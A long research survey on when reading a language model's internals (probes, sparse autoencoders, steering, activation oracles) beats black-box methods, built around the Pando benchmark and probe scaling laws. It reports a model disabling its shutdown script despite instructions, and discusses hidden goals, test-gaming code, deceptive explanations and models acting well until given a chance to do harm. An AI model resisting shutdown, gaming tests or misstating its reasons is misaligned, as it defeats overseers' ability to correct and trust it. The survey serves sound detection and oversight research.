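# When Reading a Model's Internals Beats Black-Box Methods: The Task Conditions That Matter

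## Internals methods, black-box baselines and structural obstructions

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their behaviour, often by examining the numbers inside them. Researchers have proposed using those numbers for practical tasks, such as detecting when a language model is lying or finding a goal that somebody trained into it and concealed. Simpler methods, such as questioning the model, training it on examples of good answers, or screening its output with a second program, often do better at the same tasks. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues describe a growing concern that much interpretability research has had no practical impact, and they propose judging it by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. By that standard, it matters which properties of a task make looking inside the model worthwhile.

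A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that it learns during training and that stay fixed while people use it. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token has a vector of several thousand numbers, and each layer reads that vector and adds to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and most of the tools below take their activations from it at a chosen layer.

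An internals method is any technique that reads or changes a model's activations, gradients or weights. A black-box baseline is a competing method that uses only inputs and outputs. The edge of an internals method is its gain over the best baseline that has the same data, number of queries and budget. These must match because extra data or queries would help almost any method. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such comparisons, gives every competitor the same ten labelled examples of a model's decisions and at most one further source of information, such as the output of one internals tool.

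### Tools that read or change internals

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. To build one, a researcher runs the model over labelled texts (honest and dishonest answers, say), stores the activation $h$ at one layer, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ matches the labels, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Running this kind of probe adds one dot product per token to the computation the model already does.

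Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a network trained to approximate each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. A person or another language model then names each feature after reading the texts on which it is most active. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that naming features can be hard and that the dictionary can have unexpected gaps. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, now recommends them for discovering the unexpected but prefers a purpose-built dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

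Steering changes activations. The researcher picks a direction $\Delta$ that stands for some concept and adds it to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \,\|h\| \,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to check whether Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 plans its rhymes ahead. The model normally ended a certain couplet with "rabbit". They built a direction for replacing the rabbit theme with a mouse theme and added it at the line break before the second line. "Mouse" and "house" then became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the successful lines were odd.

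The logit lens is older and simpler. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, which roughly shows which tokens the model would score highest if the computation stopped there. The output is always a ranking of single tokens, whatever the vector encodes.

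Gradient attribution identifies which parts of an input a decision depends on. For a model that answers yes or no, Zhong and colleagues compute the derivative of the gap between the two logits with respect to each part of the input. A large derivative means that a small change to that part would shift the answer. Relevance patching is a variant with different rules for passing credit back through the layers. Circuit tracing also follows the influence through features inside the network, between input and output.

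Activation verbalisers are language models that describe another model's activations in prose. One family, activation oracles, answers questions about those activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) collect activation vectors from a target model and give the oracle a prompt containing a question and one placeholder token per vector. After the oracle's second layer, they rescale each vector to the length of the activation at its placeholder and add it to that activation. They train the oracle on about a million examples, including yes-or-no classifications, predictions of nearby text and questions about hidden instructions. One test used models fine-tuned to play Taboo by hinting at a secret word without saying it. Models like these, in which researchers have planted a hidden property, are called model organisms. Researchers can score a detection method on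 them because the right answer is known.

Natural-language autoencoders, the other main family, are trained without known answers. Nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes, so nobody can grade a description of it directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives this as the reason for training a second copy of the model to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training reduces the error $\|h - R(z)\|^2$, where $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, the reconstructions recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

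A description can contain false statements even when the activation can be reconstructed well from it. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king the text never mentions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness as problems with activation oracles. It also notes that an oracle can score well by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and then answering from that text. Such a score doesn't show an advantage over black-box methods, because anyone with the text could answer by reading it.

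### The baselines, from cheapest to strongest

Of the black-box methods, a tuned prompt takes the least effort. It may contain careful instructions or a few worked examples and, where the interface allows it, the first words of the model's reply. Supplying those words is called prefill, and it makes the model continue from an opening such as "My secret is". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by the DeepMind team, ranks prefill as the state of the art for extracting secret knowledge. In the secret-keeping tests that Karvonen and colleagues took from earlier work, the strongest black-box method on all three tasks was a close relative of prefill in which the model finished a partly written message from the user. Reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, takes just as little effort as prompting.

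Taking many samples requires more compute. The investigator asks the same question hundreds of times, or in many wordings, and counts the answers. This can expose a behaviour that turns up once in a hundred replies, but rarer behaviours take more samples to find.

An output classifier is a separate model that reads the conversation and flags what it was built to find. It needs labelled examples or a good written standard, and it usually has to run on every exchange. It can only use information contained in the text.

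Fine-tuning is usually the strongest baseline because it continues the model's training on new examples and can adjust the weights to fit them. It counts as a black-box baseline, even though it computes gradients and changes weights, because it uses only input-output data and a customer can do it through a company's interface without seeing the weights. A new internals technique for making a model more honest, for example, has to beat an instruction to be honest, a prompt with examples of honesty, and fine-tuning on the same honesty data the technique used.

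### Whether a probe counts as interpretability

Researchers disagree about which techniques count as interpretability. Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, uses the word only for techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. His definition excludes a probe used only as a classifier, because using it doesn't require that understanding. It also excludes reading a chain of thought, because that doesn't involve examining the internal computation.

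*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that the field has no consensus definition and separates two ideas combined in the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". A method is "mechanistic" if it uses weights or activations, and it counts as "interpretability" if it aims to understand or explain behaviour.

| | Aim is to understand or explain | Any other aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Mechanistic interpretability | "Model internals", such as a probe that screens for misuse |
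| Uses only inputs and outputs | Black-box interpretability, such as reading a chain of thought | Standard machine learning |

The team once worked only in the top left cell and now works on anything that is either mechanistic or interpretability. Neither side would call a bare probe mechanistic interpretability, but they disagree about whether interpretability researchers should count such work as their own.

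Probes are relevant to when access to internals helps, because they cannot run without activations. If a probe beats an output classifier, that is a reason to give monitoring systems access to activations, but it is not evidence that anybody understands the model. Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier by inspecting SAE features does depend on understanding, because a person has to recognise which features carry the cue.

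### Marks's argument

In a 2025 argument about which problems interpretability researchers should choose, Marks distinguishes behavioural from non-behavioural properties of a model. A property is behavioural if a person could establish it by giving the model inputs and looking at its outputs, as with an exam score or a habit of flattering users. Which training data led a model to follow instructions is a non-behavioural question. Marks concedes that the distinction is loose, since behaviour can give evidence about non-behavioural questions. For example, asking a model the same question in many different ways might show whether its answer reflects a settled belief or motivated reasoning.

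Ordinary machine learning needs a supply of inputs and a way to judge the model's behaviour on them, such as labelled examples, expert demonstrations, or people or programs that grade the model's attempts. Optimisation then produces a model that behaves well on inputs of that kind. If a problem is easy to elicit and easy to detect, both requirements are already met, and Marks concludes that interpretability is unlikely to beat the best possible ordinary method, which may be one that nobody has tried yet. His example is a steering vector against flattery, built from contrasting examples of flattering and candid replies. The same examples could be used to fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning is very good at fitting demonstrations.

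A case from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* fits the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal under a warning that it would shut down before the end, and it sometimes disabled the script that would shut it down. It did so in some runs even after a plain request to allow the shutdown. The researchers began with the chain of thought, which pointed to a conflict between two instructions, finishing the problems and accepting the shutdown. They rewrote the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, and the model then complied every time. They never opened the model up. (The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models still resisted occasionally under the clearer instruction, so the explanation does not carry over to every model.)

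This is a rule of thumb based on the general record of machine learning, and it doesn't specify how much data is enough. The exceptions are the more useful part. Marks describes two, which he calls structural obstructions. These are features of a problem that limit the available data, or the ability to judge behaviour on those data, so that ordinary training cannot solve the problem.

One structural obstruction is that the overseer knows too little to judge what the model did. Suppose a model writes code that games its tests, and the trick is too subtle for human reviewers to catch even with AI assistance. More examples will not help if nobody can label them. Ordinary training will therefore struggle, but as Marks points out, that alone gives no reason to expect internals methods to help. They might help if the model represents that the code is a cheat and questioning the model does not reveal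 it. Both conditions need evidence, and the second is easier to assume without checking.

The other obstruction is a constraint on the data. Every X-ray of pneumonia in a training set may come from one hospital and every healthy one from another, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the hospital. Or a model may behave well until it sees proof, which no test designer can forge, that it has a real chance to do harm. In other cases the data exist but do not settle the question. A model might report what it believes or what it predicts its overseers believe, and an overseer who looks at a case where the two differ cannot tell which one the model is reporting. For such cases Marks suggests "cognitive oversight", which means judging a model by whether it performs the right computation, not only by whether it produces the right output.

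Marks cautions that when data or judgement are limited, the ordinary response is to get better data or judge more carefully, and that outside research, this is usually simpler and worth trying first. An obstruction favours internals methods only to the extent that it remains after that attempt. He also admits that it is slightly odd to start from a set of tools and look for problems to suit them, and he expects that there are obstructions he has not listed.

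### Five conditions that might give internals an edge

When labels are scarce, a probe could use distinctions the model already represents, while a classifier trained from a handful of examples has to learn them. The data may lack the cases that would separate the right rule from a wrong one, so training on more of the same data would not help. A model's outputs may omit or misstate what it represents, while its activations might encode a belief, a secret or a recognition of being tested that no transcript shows. The event that matters may be so rare or hard to stage that investigators have hardly any outputs to judge. Finally, running a good output classifier on every exchange may take too much compute or time, while a probe reuses computation the model has already done. This last condition falls outside Marks's argument because the baseline works and the only obstacle is the compute or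 time it requires.

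## What a readout must add to what can be learned by asking

In all five conditions, an investigator might learn something from a model's internals that questioning the model would not reveal. It is easy to think this has happened when it hasn't. If an internals tool finds a goal that a model was concealing, but the model would have stated that goal in reply to a well-chosen prompt, the tool worked but gave no advantage over prompting. Zhong and colleagues use the term "elicitation confounder" for the mistake of crediting a tool, in an evaluation, with reading something inside the model that prompting alone could have recovered. They designed Pando to rule out this mistake, and they proved a limit on how much any readout can add for someone who has already questioned the model.

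### A ceiling on the possible gain

The proof concerns a prediction task. An investigator has put some questions to a model and wants to predict its answer, yes or no, to a new one. Five symbols describe the situation:

- $D$ is the transcript, meaning the inputs tried so far and the model's answers to them.
- $V$ is whatever explanation the investigator got the model to give.
- $W$ is the readout, meaning the output of an internals tool.
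- $X$ is the new input.
- $Y$ is the model's answer to $X$, coded as 0 or 1.

Let $a$ be the accuracy of the best possible predictor that sees $D$, $V$ and $X$, and let $a_W$ be the accuracy of the best one that sees $W$ as well. The gain from the readout is $a_W - a$, and it has a floor and a ceiling:

$$0 \;\le\; a_W - a \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

The conditional mutual information $I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)$ is the average amount by which learning $W$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows $D$, $V$ and $X$. It is measured in nats. Settling a yes-or-no question with even odds takes about 0.693 nats (one bit) of information.

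The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore $W$. To prove the right-hand inequality, we start with the best predictor, which picks whichever answer is more probable. Its accuracy therefore depends only on how far the probability of "yes" is from one half. Learning $W$ changes that probability, and accuracy cannot rise by more than the average size of the change. By Pinsker's inequality, the change is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities with and without $W$. The average of that divergence over all cases is the conditional mutual information.

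A readout that supplies 0.02 nats can therefore add at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.10$, or 10 percentage points. A gain of 4 points requires at least $2 \times 0.04^2 = 0.0032$ nats. Both amounts are tiny compared with 0.693 nats, so the ceiling rarely rules out a modest improvement unless the readout adds almost no information.

The formula gives only an upper limit, and a readout can carry plenty of information without improving accuracy. Suppose the transcript already makes "yes" 90 per cent likely, and the readout moves this to either 80 or 100 per cent with equal probability. The readout supplies about 0.075 nats, for which the formula allows a gain of 19 points, but the actual gain is zero because the best guess is "yes" in every case. If the readout instead moves the probability from 50 per cent to either 40 or 60, it supplies only about 0.02 nats but adds 10 points of accuracy, the most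 the formula allows. A readout improves accuracy only where it changes the best guess, so it helps most when the investigator would otherwise be close to guessing.

Nobody can measure this quantity directly in a real audit. The inequality is most useful when the quantity is zero. If $V$ states the model's rule in full, then $V$ and $X$ together determine $Y$, and no readout can help. A test that leaves out $V$ will miss this. The fair comparison therefore gives both sides the same transcript and explanation, and adds the readout to only one.

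### How activations can contain anything new

A model computes its activations from the input and a fixed set of weights, so reading them seems to add nothing for an investigator who knows the input and can question the model freely. The data-processing inequality from information theory appears to support this, because it implies that no computation on $X$ can increase the information that $X$ carries about another variable. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes from it that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations hold exactly as much information about a grammatical property as the original sentence does.

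A readout can help predict a model's answers because the investigator doesn't know the weights, which together with the input $X$ determine the answer $Y$. A readout taken on old inputs gives evidence about the weights, and a short transcript leaves much about them unknown. The readout adds less as the transcript grows. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) uses the extreme case in a proof. If an investigator may send any number of prompts and receives the full next-token probabilities each time, querying every possible text up to the maximum length determines a finite model completely, so access to internals adds nothing about what the model will output. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already gives about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens, so no real investigator could query them all.

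Limited computation is another way out, and it matters when the question is about a text, such as whether it contains a lie. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. In principle the messages contain the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but a reader without the key learns nothing. The paper replaces ordinary information with a measure that depends on the reader. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of predictors the reader is able to use (linear classifiers, say). The usable information is

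$$I_{\mathcal{F}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y \mid X)$$

where $Y$ is now whatever the reader wants to predict, $H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{F}$ achieves when it sees $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y)$ is the lowest it achieves without $X$. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds. If $\mathcal{F}$ is restricted, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. A language model's layers do comparable work when they turn a page of text into a vector from which a linear probe can read off the answer. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) puts it compactly: learned representations cannot have more Shannon information about a label than the input has, but they can have more usable information. Limited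 data has a similar effect. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), the data-processing inequality fails for a version of mutual information that takes account of how few examples the learner has.

A probe usually competes with another language model that reads the same text and does similar computation on it, rather than with a linear classifier running on raw text. This weakens the argument from limited computation, because the activations may hold little usable information beyond what the other model can extract from the text. Using the activations may still take less compute.

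Finally, some questions are about how a network arrives at its outputs. Even a complete table of those outputs isn't enough to answer them, because two networks with different weights can give identical outputs on every input. One such question is whether Claude had chosen its rhyme before it began the line, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested by steering.

### Three kinds of edge

An internals method can therefore beat asking for three different reasons, and a different baseline would remove the advantage in each case.

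A readout has an informational edge when the question concerns the model's internal computation and no set of outputs would settle it, so more queries don't remove the edge. The bound above still applies if $Y$ stands for a yes-or-no fact about the model, because the proof assumes only that $Y$ takes two values. Such a readout is hard to score because there is usually no independent record of the right answer for an ordinary trained model. If a behavioural test could supply one, an investigator could have used that test instead of the readout.

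A readout saves samples when outputs could eventually answer the question but the readout answers it with fewer queries or labels. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest example. The gradient of a linear model $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle$ with respect to $x$ is $w$, so one gradient query reveals the whole model. An ordinary query reveals only one number, so a model with $d$ inputs takes $d$ of them. For a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units, under some conditions on the weights, the paper proves that about $h \log h$ gradient queries are enough, while ordinary queries must number at least on the order of $dh$. In experiments on handwritten digits, a copy of a small image classifier reached 95 per cent accuracy with 10 gradient queries or 1,000 ordinary ones. The saving was smaller for bigger networks, at about tenfold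 for the standard image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet-18.

Milli and colleagues also show how to approximate the gradient using only queries. An investigator changes one input coordinate by a small step $s$, divides the change in output by $s$, and repeats this for every coordinate. This takes about $d$ extra queries, so the advantage of having the gradient is roughly a factor of $d$, and it disappears for anyone who can make the extra queries. The method needs a numerical output, because a small step usually doesn't change a "yes" or "no" answer.

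Extra information can reduce the number of queries needed even when it doesn't come from a model's internals. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, reports that if each answer comes with a nearby input that would have received a different answer, attackers can reconstruct a decision tree exactly, often with orders of magnitude fewer queries.

An internals method has an efficiency advantage when a black-box method could give the same answer from the same data but would need more computation or time. For example, a probe that performs as well as an output classifier with a small fraction of the computation has this advantage, even though it provides no new information.

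### The Pando experiment

Pando tests whether tools find anything beyond what is in a fixed transcript. Each of its models makes one kind of yes-or-no decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Every input has ten named fields, five with two possible values (black or white, new or used) and five with whole numbers, such as price or horsepower. The decision follows a randomly drawn tree that tests one to four of the fields, and the number of fields tested is the tree's depth. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, on 100,000 examples per tree and kept only models that followed their tree more than 95 per cent of the time. Training the rule into the weights matters because a tool could have read it directly from a prompt.

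The experiment also controls what explanation, if any, each model gives for its decisions. Some models learned to add a true reason after each answer ("yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70"), and others learned to give only the answer. The rest learned to answer correctly but justify the answer with a different tree that shares no fields with the real one. There are 720 models in total, twenty for each combination of setting, depth and type of explanation.

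Every competitor receives ten labelled examples with randomly chosen inputs, and any readout covers those same ten inputs. In most cases, two language models make the predictions. GPT-5.1 turns the examples and any readout into a written rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new inputs. The score is how often the predictions match what the fine-tuned model did. AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours, puts no comparable limit on questioning.

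The researchers used prefill as the black-box way of asking for an explanation. They supplied the answer and the word "because", and the model continued for ten tokens. Another black-box competitor, tree voting, generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten answers and combines the votes of the rest. It has an unusual advantage because it assumes, correctly, that the rule is a tree.

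| What the agent had besides ten answers | Accuracy, true explanations | Accuracy, no explanations | Accuracy, misleading explanations | Field score, no explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Prefilled explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Knowledge that the rule is a tree (tree voting) | 76.3 | 77.1 | 78.5 | 68.0 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
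| Gradient attribution | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

All figures are percentages averaged over 240 models, and the 90 per cent confidence intervals for accuracy are about two points either way. The field score (an F1 score) measures whether the agent named the right fields, not whether it got the thresholds right.

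The column for true explanations shows the elicitation confounder. Relevance patching beats the ten answers alone by 6.4 points there, a bigger lead than in either of the other columns. A study without a prefill baseline would have reported this as a success for interpretability, but having the model continue from the word "because" gained 8.8 points.

When models gave no explanations, relevance patching led the ten answers alone by 4.7 points and prefill by 3.3. When the explanations were misleading, prefill did slightly worse than having no explanation, because agents picked up some of the false fields. They named a false field 21.8 per cent of the time, against 15.2 per cent expected by chance. Relevance patching still led the ten answers alone by 3.7 points.

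With three labelled answers instead of ten, the lead grew to about 10 points, both for models with no explanations and for models with misleading ones. It narrowed as the number of answers rose towards 50, which is what we would expect if the readout's advantage is that it needs fewer samples. The way the researchers established which fields a model used also suggests this. They varied each field 10,000 times while holding the others fixed and recorded whether the answer changed, so with enough queries an investigator could identify the fields by a black-box method alone.

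The difficulty of the rule also mattered. Relevance patching led by 6.5 points on two-field rules, but on four-field rules every method scored between 57 and 61 per cent, not far above guessing. Yet the readout's lead in naming the right fields grew from 6.1 points at depth one to 22.7 at depth four. Agents could not turn this better knowledge of the fields into better predictions, because a complete tree of depth four has 15 internal nodes and knowing which fields matter doesn't give their thresholds.

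### Why most of the tools added nothing

The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing did about as well as no tool, and circuit tracing did somewhat worse in two of the three columns. More material can make a real agent less accurate, even though the left-hand side of the bound guarantees that it can't do so for the best possible predictor. Circuit tracing gave GPT-5.1 up to about 200,000 tokens of output to read.

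To find out what each tool was picking up, Zhong and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in its importance scores came from which field was scored, what value the field had, and whether the model's rule used it. The scores covered the five two-valued fields in 80 car-buying models.

| Tool | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
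| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, favouring ones that are rarely active | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens scores depended only on which field was being scored. An SAE readout has the same problem. For a used BMW, it lists features for car brands and vehicle condition whether or not the rule depends on them, so an agent reading the list learns that the text is about a car, which it already knew. In one version, an average of 123 active features had labels mentioning the car's condition when the rule used condition, compared with 110 when it didn't. The count for colour was zero in both cases.

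Gradients avoid this because they measure how much the answer would change if a field changed. Zhong and colleagues describe this as the difference between how a model represents the task and how it computes the decision. In a separate test on all ten fields, about 90 per cent of comparisons gave a field a higher relevance patching score when the rule used it than when it didn't, while SAE scores did no better than chance.

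This suggests that, beyond giving access to internals, a readout has to isolate the thing in question, which may be buried in a list of everything the model represents. Better engineering did not clearly solve this problem. An automated research agent tried 78 versions of the method over 25.5 hours and discarded more than 45 ideas, including several based on SAEs, attention weights and hidden states. Its best version beat relevance patching by one or two points and still relied on the same signal.

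### How far the results carry

Tree voting is the most awkward result for the internals methods. With misleading explanations, it reached 78.5 per cent accuracy using only the ten answers, against 78.7 for relevance patching and 79.5 for the best version of the automated agent. So GPT-5.1 had not extracted everything in the transcript, and relevance patching may have been partly helping it use the same ten answers. The formal bound compares ideal predictors, so it cannot be used to separate that help from new information from the internals. Tree voting is in one way too strong a baseline, because in a real audit nobody would know the form of the rule in advance. Relevance patching was also clearly better at naming the right fields, scoring 78.4 to tree voting's 68.0 when models gave no explanations. This is better evidence than the accuracy figures that the readout adds something.

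When explanations were true, relevance patching scored lower than prefill, but a readout can score lower than a baseline and still improve it when the two are combined. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures that improvement by training one classifier on a baseline and another on the baseline together with a model's activations, then taking the difference between their results. In the language model RoBERTa, comparing the activations with the baseline separately had suggested that information about parts of speech fades in later layers. The joint comparison showed that only the portion already available from the word itself fades, while the rest persists much deeper. In Pando's main comparison, each agent received either the explanation or a readout, but not both, so the results don't show whether adding relevance patching would have raised the score of 81.8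 per cent. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a design closer to the formal condition, in which an auditing classifier starts with a model's predictions and then gains access to its raw scores and its hidden layers, one step at a time.

Pando's investigators also could not choose their questions. The ten inputs were random, and at greater depths random inputs often miss the informative branches. An investigator who could change one field at a time might find the single field in a depth-one rule with little more than ten well-chosen queries. Zhong and colleagues name adaptive questioning as the natural next step. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) sets up a test of this kind, in which GPT-6 Astra looks for planted flaws by writing code that queries a medical model on any inputs it chooses. The medical model returns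 numerical log-odds, which would also allow the finite-difference trick. For two of the networks, the auditor also works with the weights. Until someone runs Pando with an adaptive-questioning baseline, its gains have been shown only for investigators who have a few answers and cannot choose their queries.

The gain also depends on details of training. The main results come from models trained on about a thousand differently worded templates and tested on a new wording. In that setup, relevance patching beat the ten answers by 6.3 points for car-buying models with no explanations. The lead fell to 2.2 points when the researchers trained and tested such models on one fixed prose format. With misleading explanations and the same fixed format, it was 1.1 points.

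There are also reasons to distrust the null results. The team used SAEs from the original Gemma model without retraining them on the fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning on one narrow task may also have damaged the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the released Pando models and found that their chat quality had fallen to 85.7 per cent of the original model's, and that they scored 46.7 per cent on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. One released model, trained to give a bare yes or no, produced no reasons when asked to explain. This weakens the black-box baseline, because a less damaged model might have given some.

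Wang and colleagues then retrained the 80 models on the same rules using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one response over another. This changed the models' general abilities less than the original training had. The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat scores had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models with planted quirks, it also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). The logit lens may therefore have failed in Pando partly because of how the models were made, though neither finding shows that it beats a good black-box method.

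The Pando paper's results hint at the same thing, although the paper concludes that mixing ordinary text into the training data did not significantly help the weaker tools. With web text mixed in, agents with the logit lens scored 82.8 per cent and agents with only the ten answers scored 78.4, averaged over 60 models. With instruction-following data mixed in, the agents with the logit lens did slightly worse than those with only the answers. A difference that appears with only one of the two mixtures is weak evidence, but it is enough to leave the question open.

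Zhong and colleagues consider their negative results more informative than their positive ones because a tool that fails on clean, simple rules is unlikely to work on harder ones. That is reasonable if the simple setting is easier for every tool, but the damage to the models makes this less certain. The positive results are more plainly limited, because each field in Pando corresponds to a few identifiable words in the input, which suits a method that assigns importance to words. A real model's reasons may depend on something no particular word expresses. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also notes that it is unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours transfer to behaviours that arise naturally.

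## Scarce, unbalanced or missing labels

Suppose a bank has twenty examples of a new kind of fraudulent message. A language model was trained on a lot of text about fraud, and if one of its layers encodes the difference between fraudulent and honest messages, a probe only has to find the direction along which they differ. The simplest way is to average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. In a model with 3,584 numbers per activation, countless directions will perfectly separate a few dozen messages, so this method works only if the difference between fraudulent and honest messages is large compared with the other variation among them.

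The main objection is that prompting the model uses the same knowledge as reading its activations. Asking the model whether a message is fraudulent requires no labels, and the bank can include any labeled messages it has in the prompt as worked examples. Fine-tuning also starts from the same pretrained weights. A shortage of labels is therefore a good reason to use a pretrained model, but doesn't by itself justify reading its activations.

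A probe has an advantage only when the model represents a concept that the investigator can neither describe nor get the model to report. An investigator might recognise cases on sight without being able to write down a rule. Or a model might encode something that it states badly, and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) proposes number comparison as an example. The paper reports fine-tuning a model with the loss of a probe on its activations added to the ordinary loss. Among the settings tried, a small positive weight on the probe's loss gave the most accurate stated comparisons on validation data. If training can move the information into the model's answers, though, the probe's advantage lasts only until someone does that training.

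Having few weights also does not make a probe the safest choice when training data are scarce. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark for classifying infrastructure in satellite images, includes a test with 30 per cent of the training data. Linear probes on pretrained models kept more of their performance than a conventional supervised baseline, but fine-tuned models kept the most. Thirty per cent of an image dataset is very different from twenty messages, so this result is only weak evidence about language models.

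### How many labels a probe needs

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 language models using between 32 and a million labels. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many public safety datasets were too easy. The words alone often revealed the label, and on several datasets probes scored close to the maximum with 32 examples. Wu and Wei therefore built new datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that determine the label, such as a true and a false statement about which military service someone joined.

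On these true and false statements, with the Qwen2.5 family of models and a probe that reads every layer and token, the error (one minus AUROC) roughly followed

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{D_0}{D + D_0}, \qquad E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

Here $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters, $D$ is the number of labels, and $E(N)$ is the error that remains when labels are plentiful. $D_0$ is the number of labels at which the probe's error has fallen halfway from chance to $E(N)$. It was 8,200 for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 240 for the largest (72 billion). For the largest model, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.55 with 32 labels, 0.86 with 1,000 and 0.94 with unlimited labels. So with the same number of labels, a probe can be nearly perfect on an easy dataset and close to guessing on a hard one.

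$D_0$ is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of model size, so a model four times as large needs about half as many labels. The constant also depends on the model family. It is more than eight times smaller for the newer Qwen3.5 models, which puts $D_0$ at about 130 labels for a model with 9 billion parameters. A simpler probe that reads one layer at the last token also approaches its floor with fewer labels. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the simpler probe was better up to about 9,100 labels, and the larger probe was better after that.

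These laws compare probes with other probes. Larger models also tend to answer better when prompted, so even though probes need fewer labels as models grow, that doesn't show they are improving relative to prompting.

Safety work often has thousands of ordinary transcripts but only a handful of bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives they had (1,750 emails for a spam task and 340 answers for an honesty task). Using all the negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. The gain almost vanished with 50 to 150 positives. Doubling the spam examples with messages written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but using generated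 messages to expand the set tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse.

Neither task can show that probes outperform prompting. Tyagi and Heimersheim wanted to test whether a probe detects what a model believes, so for the spam evaluation they kept only emails that the model classified correctly when given a few worked examples in a prompt. That prompt therefore scores 100 per cent on the evaluation. For the honesty task, they kept questions that the model answered correctly under neutral wording but got wrong under pressure. An investigator could catch the same lies by asking each question again without the pressure and comparing the answers.

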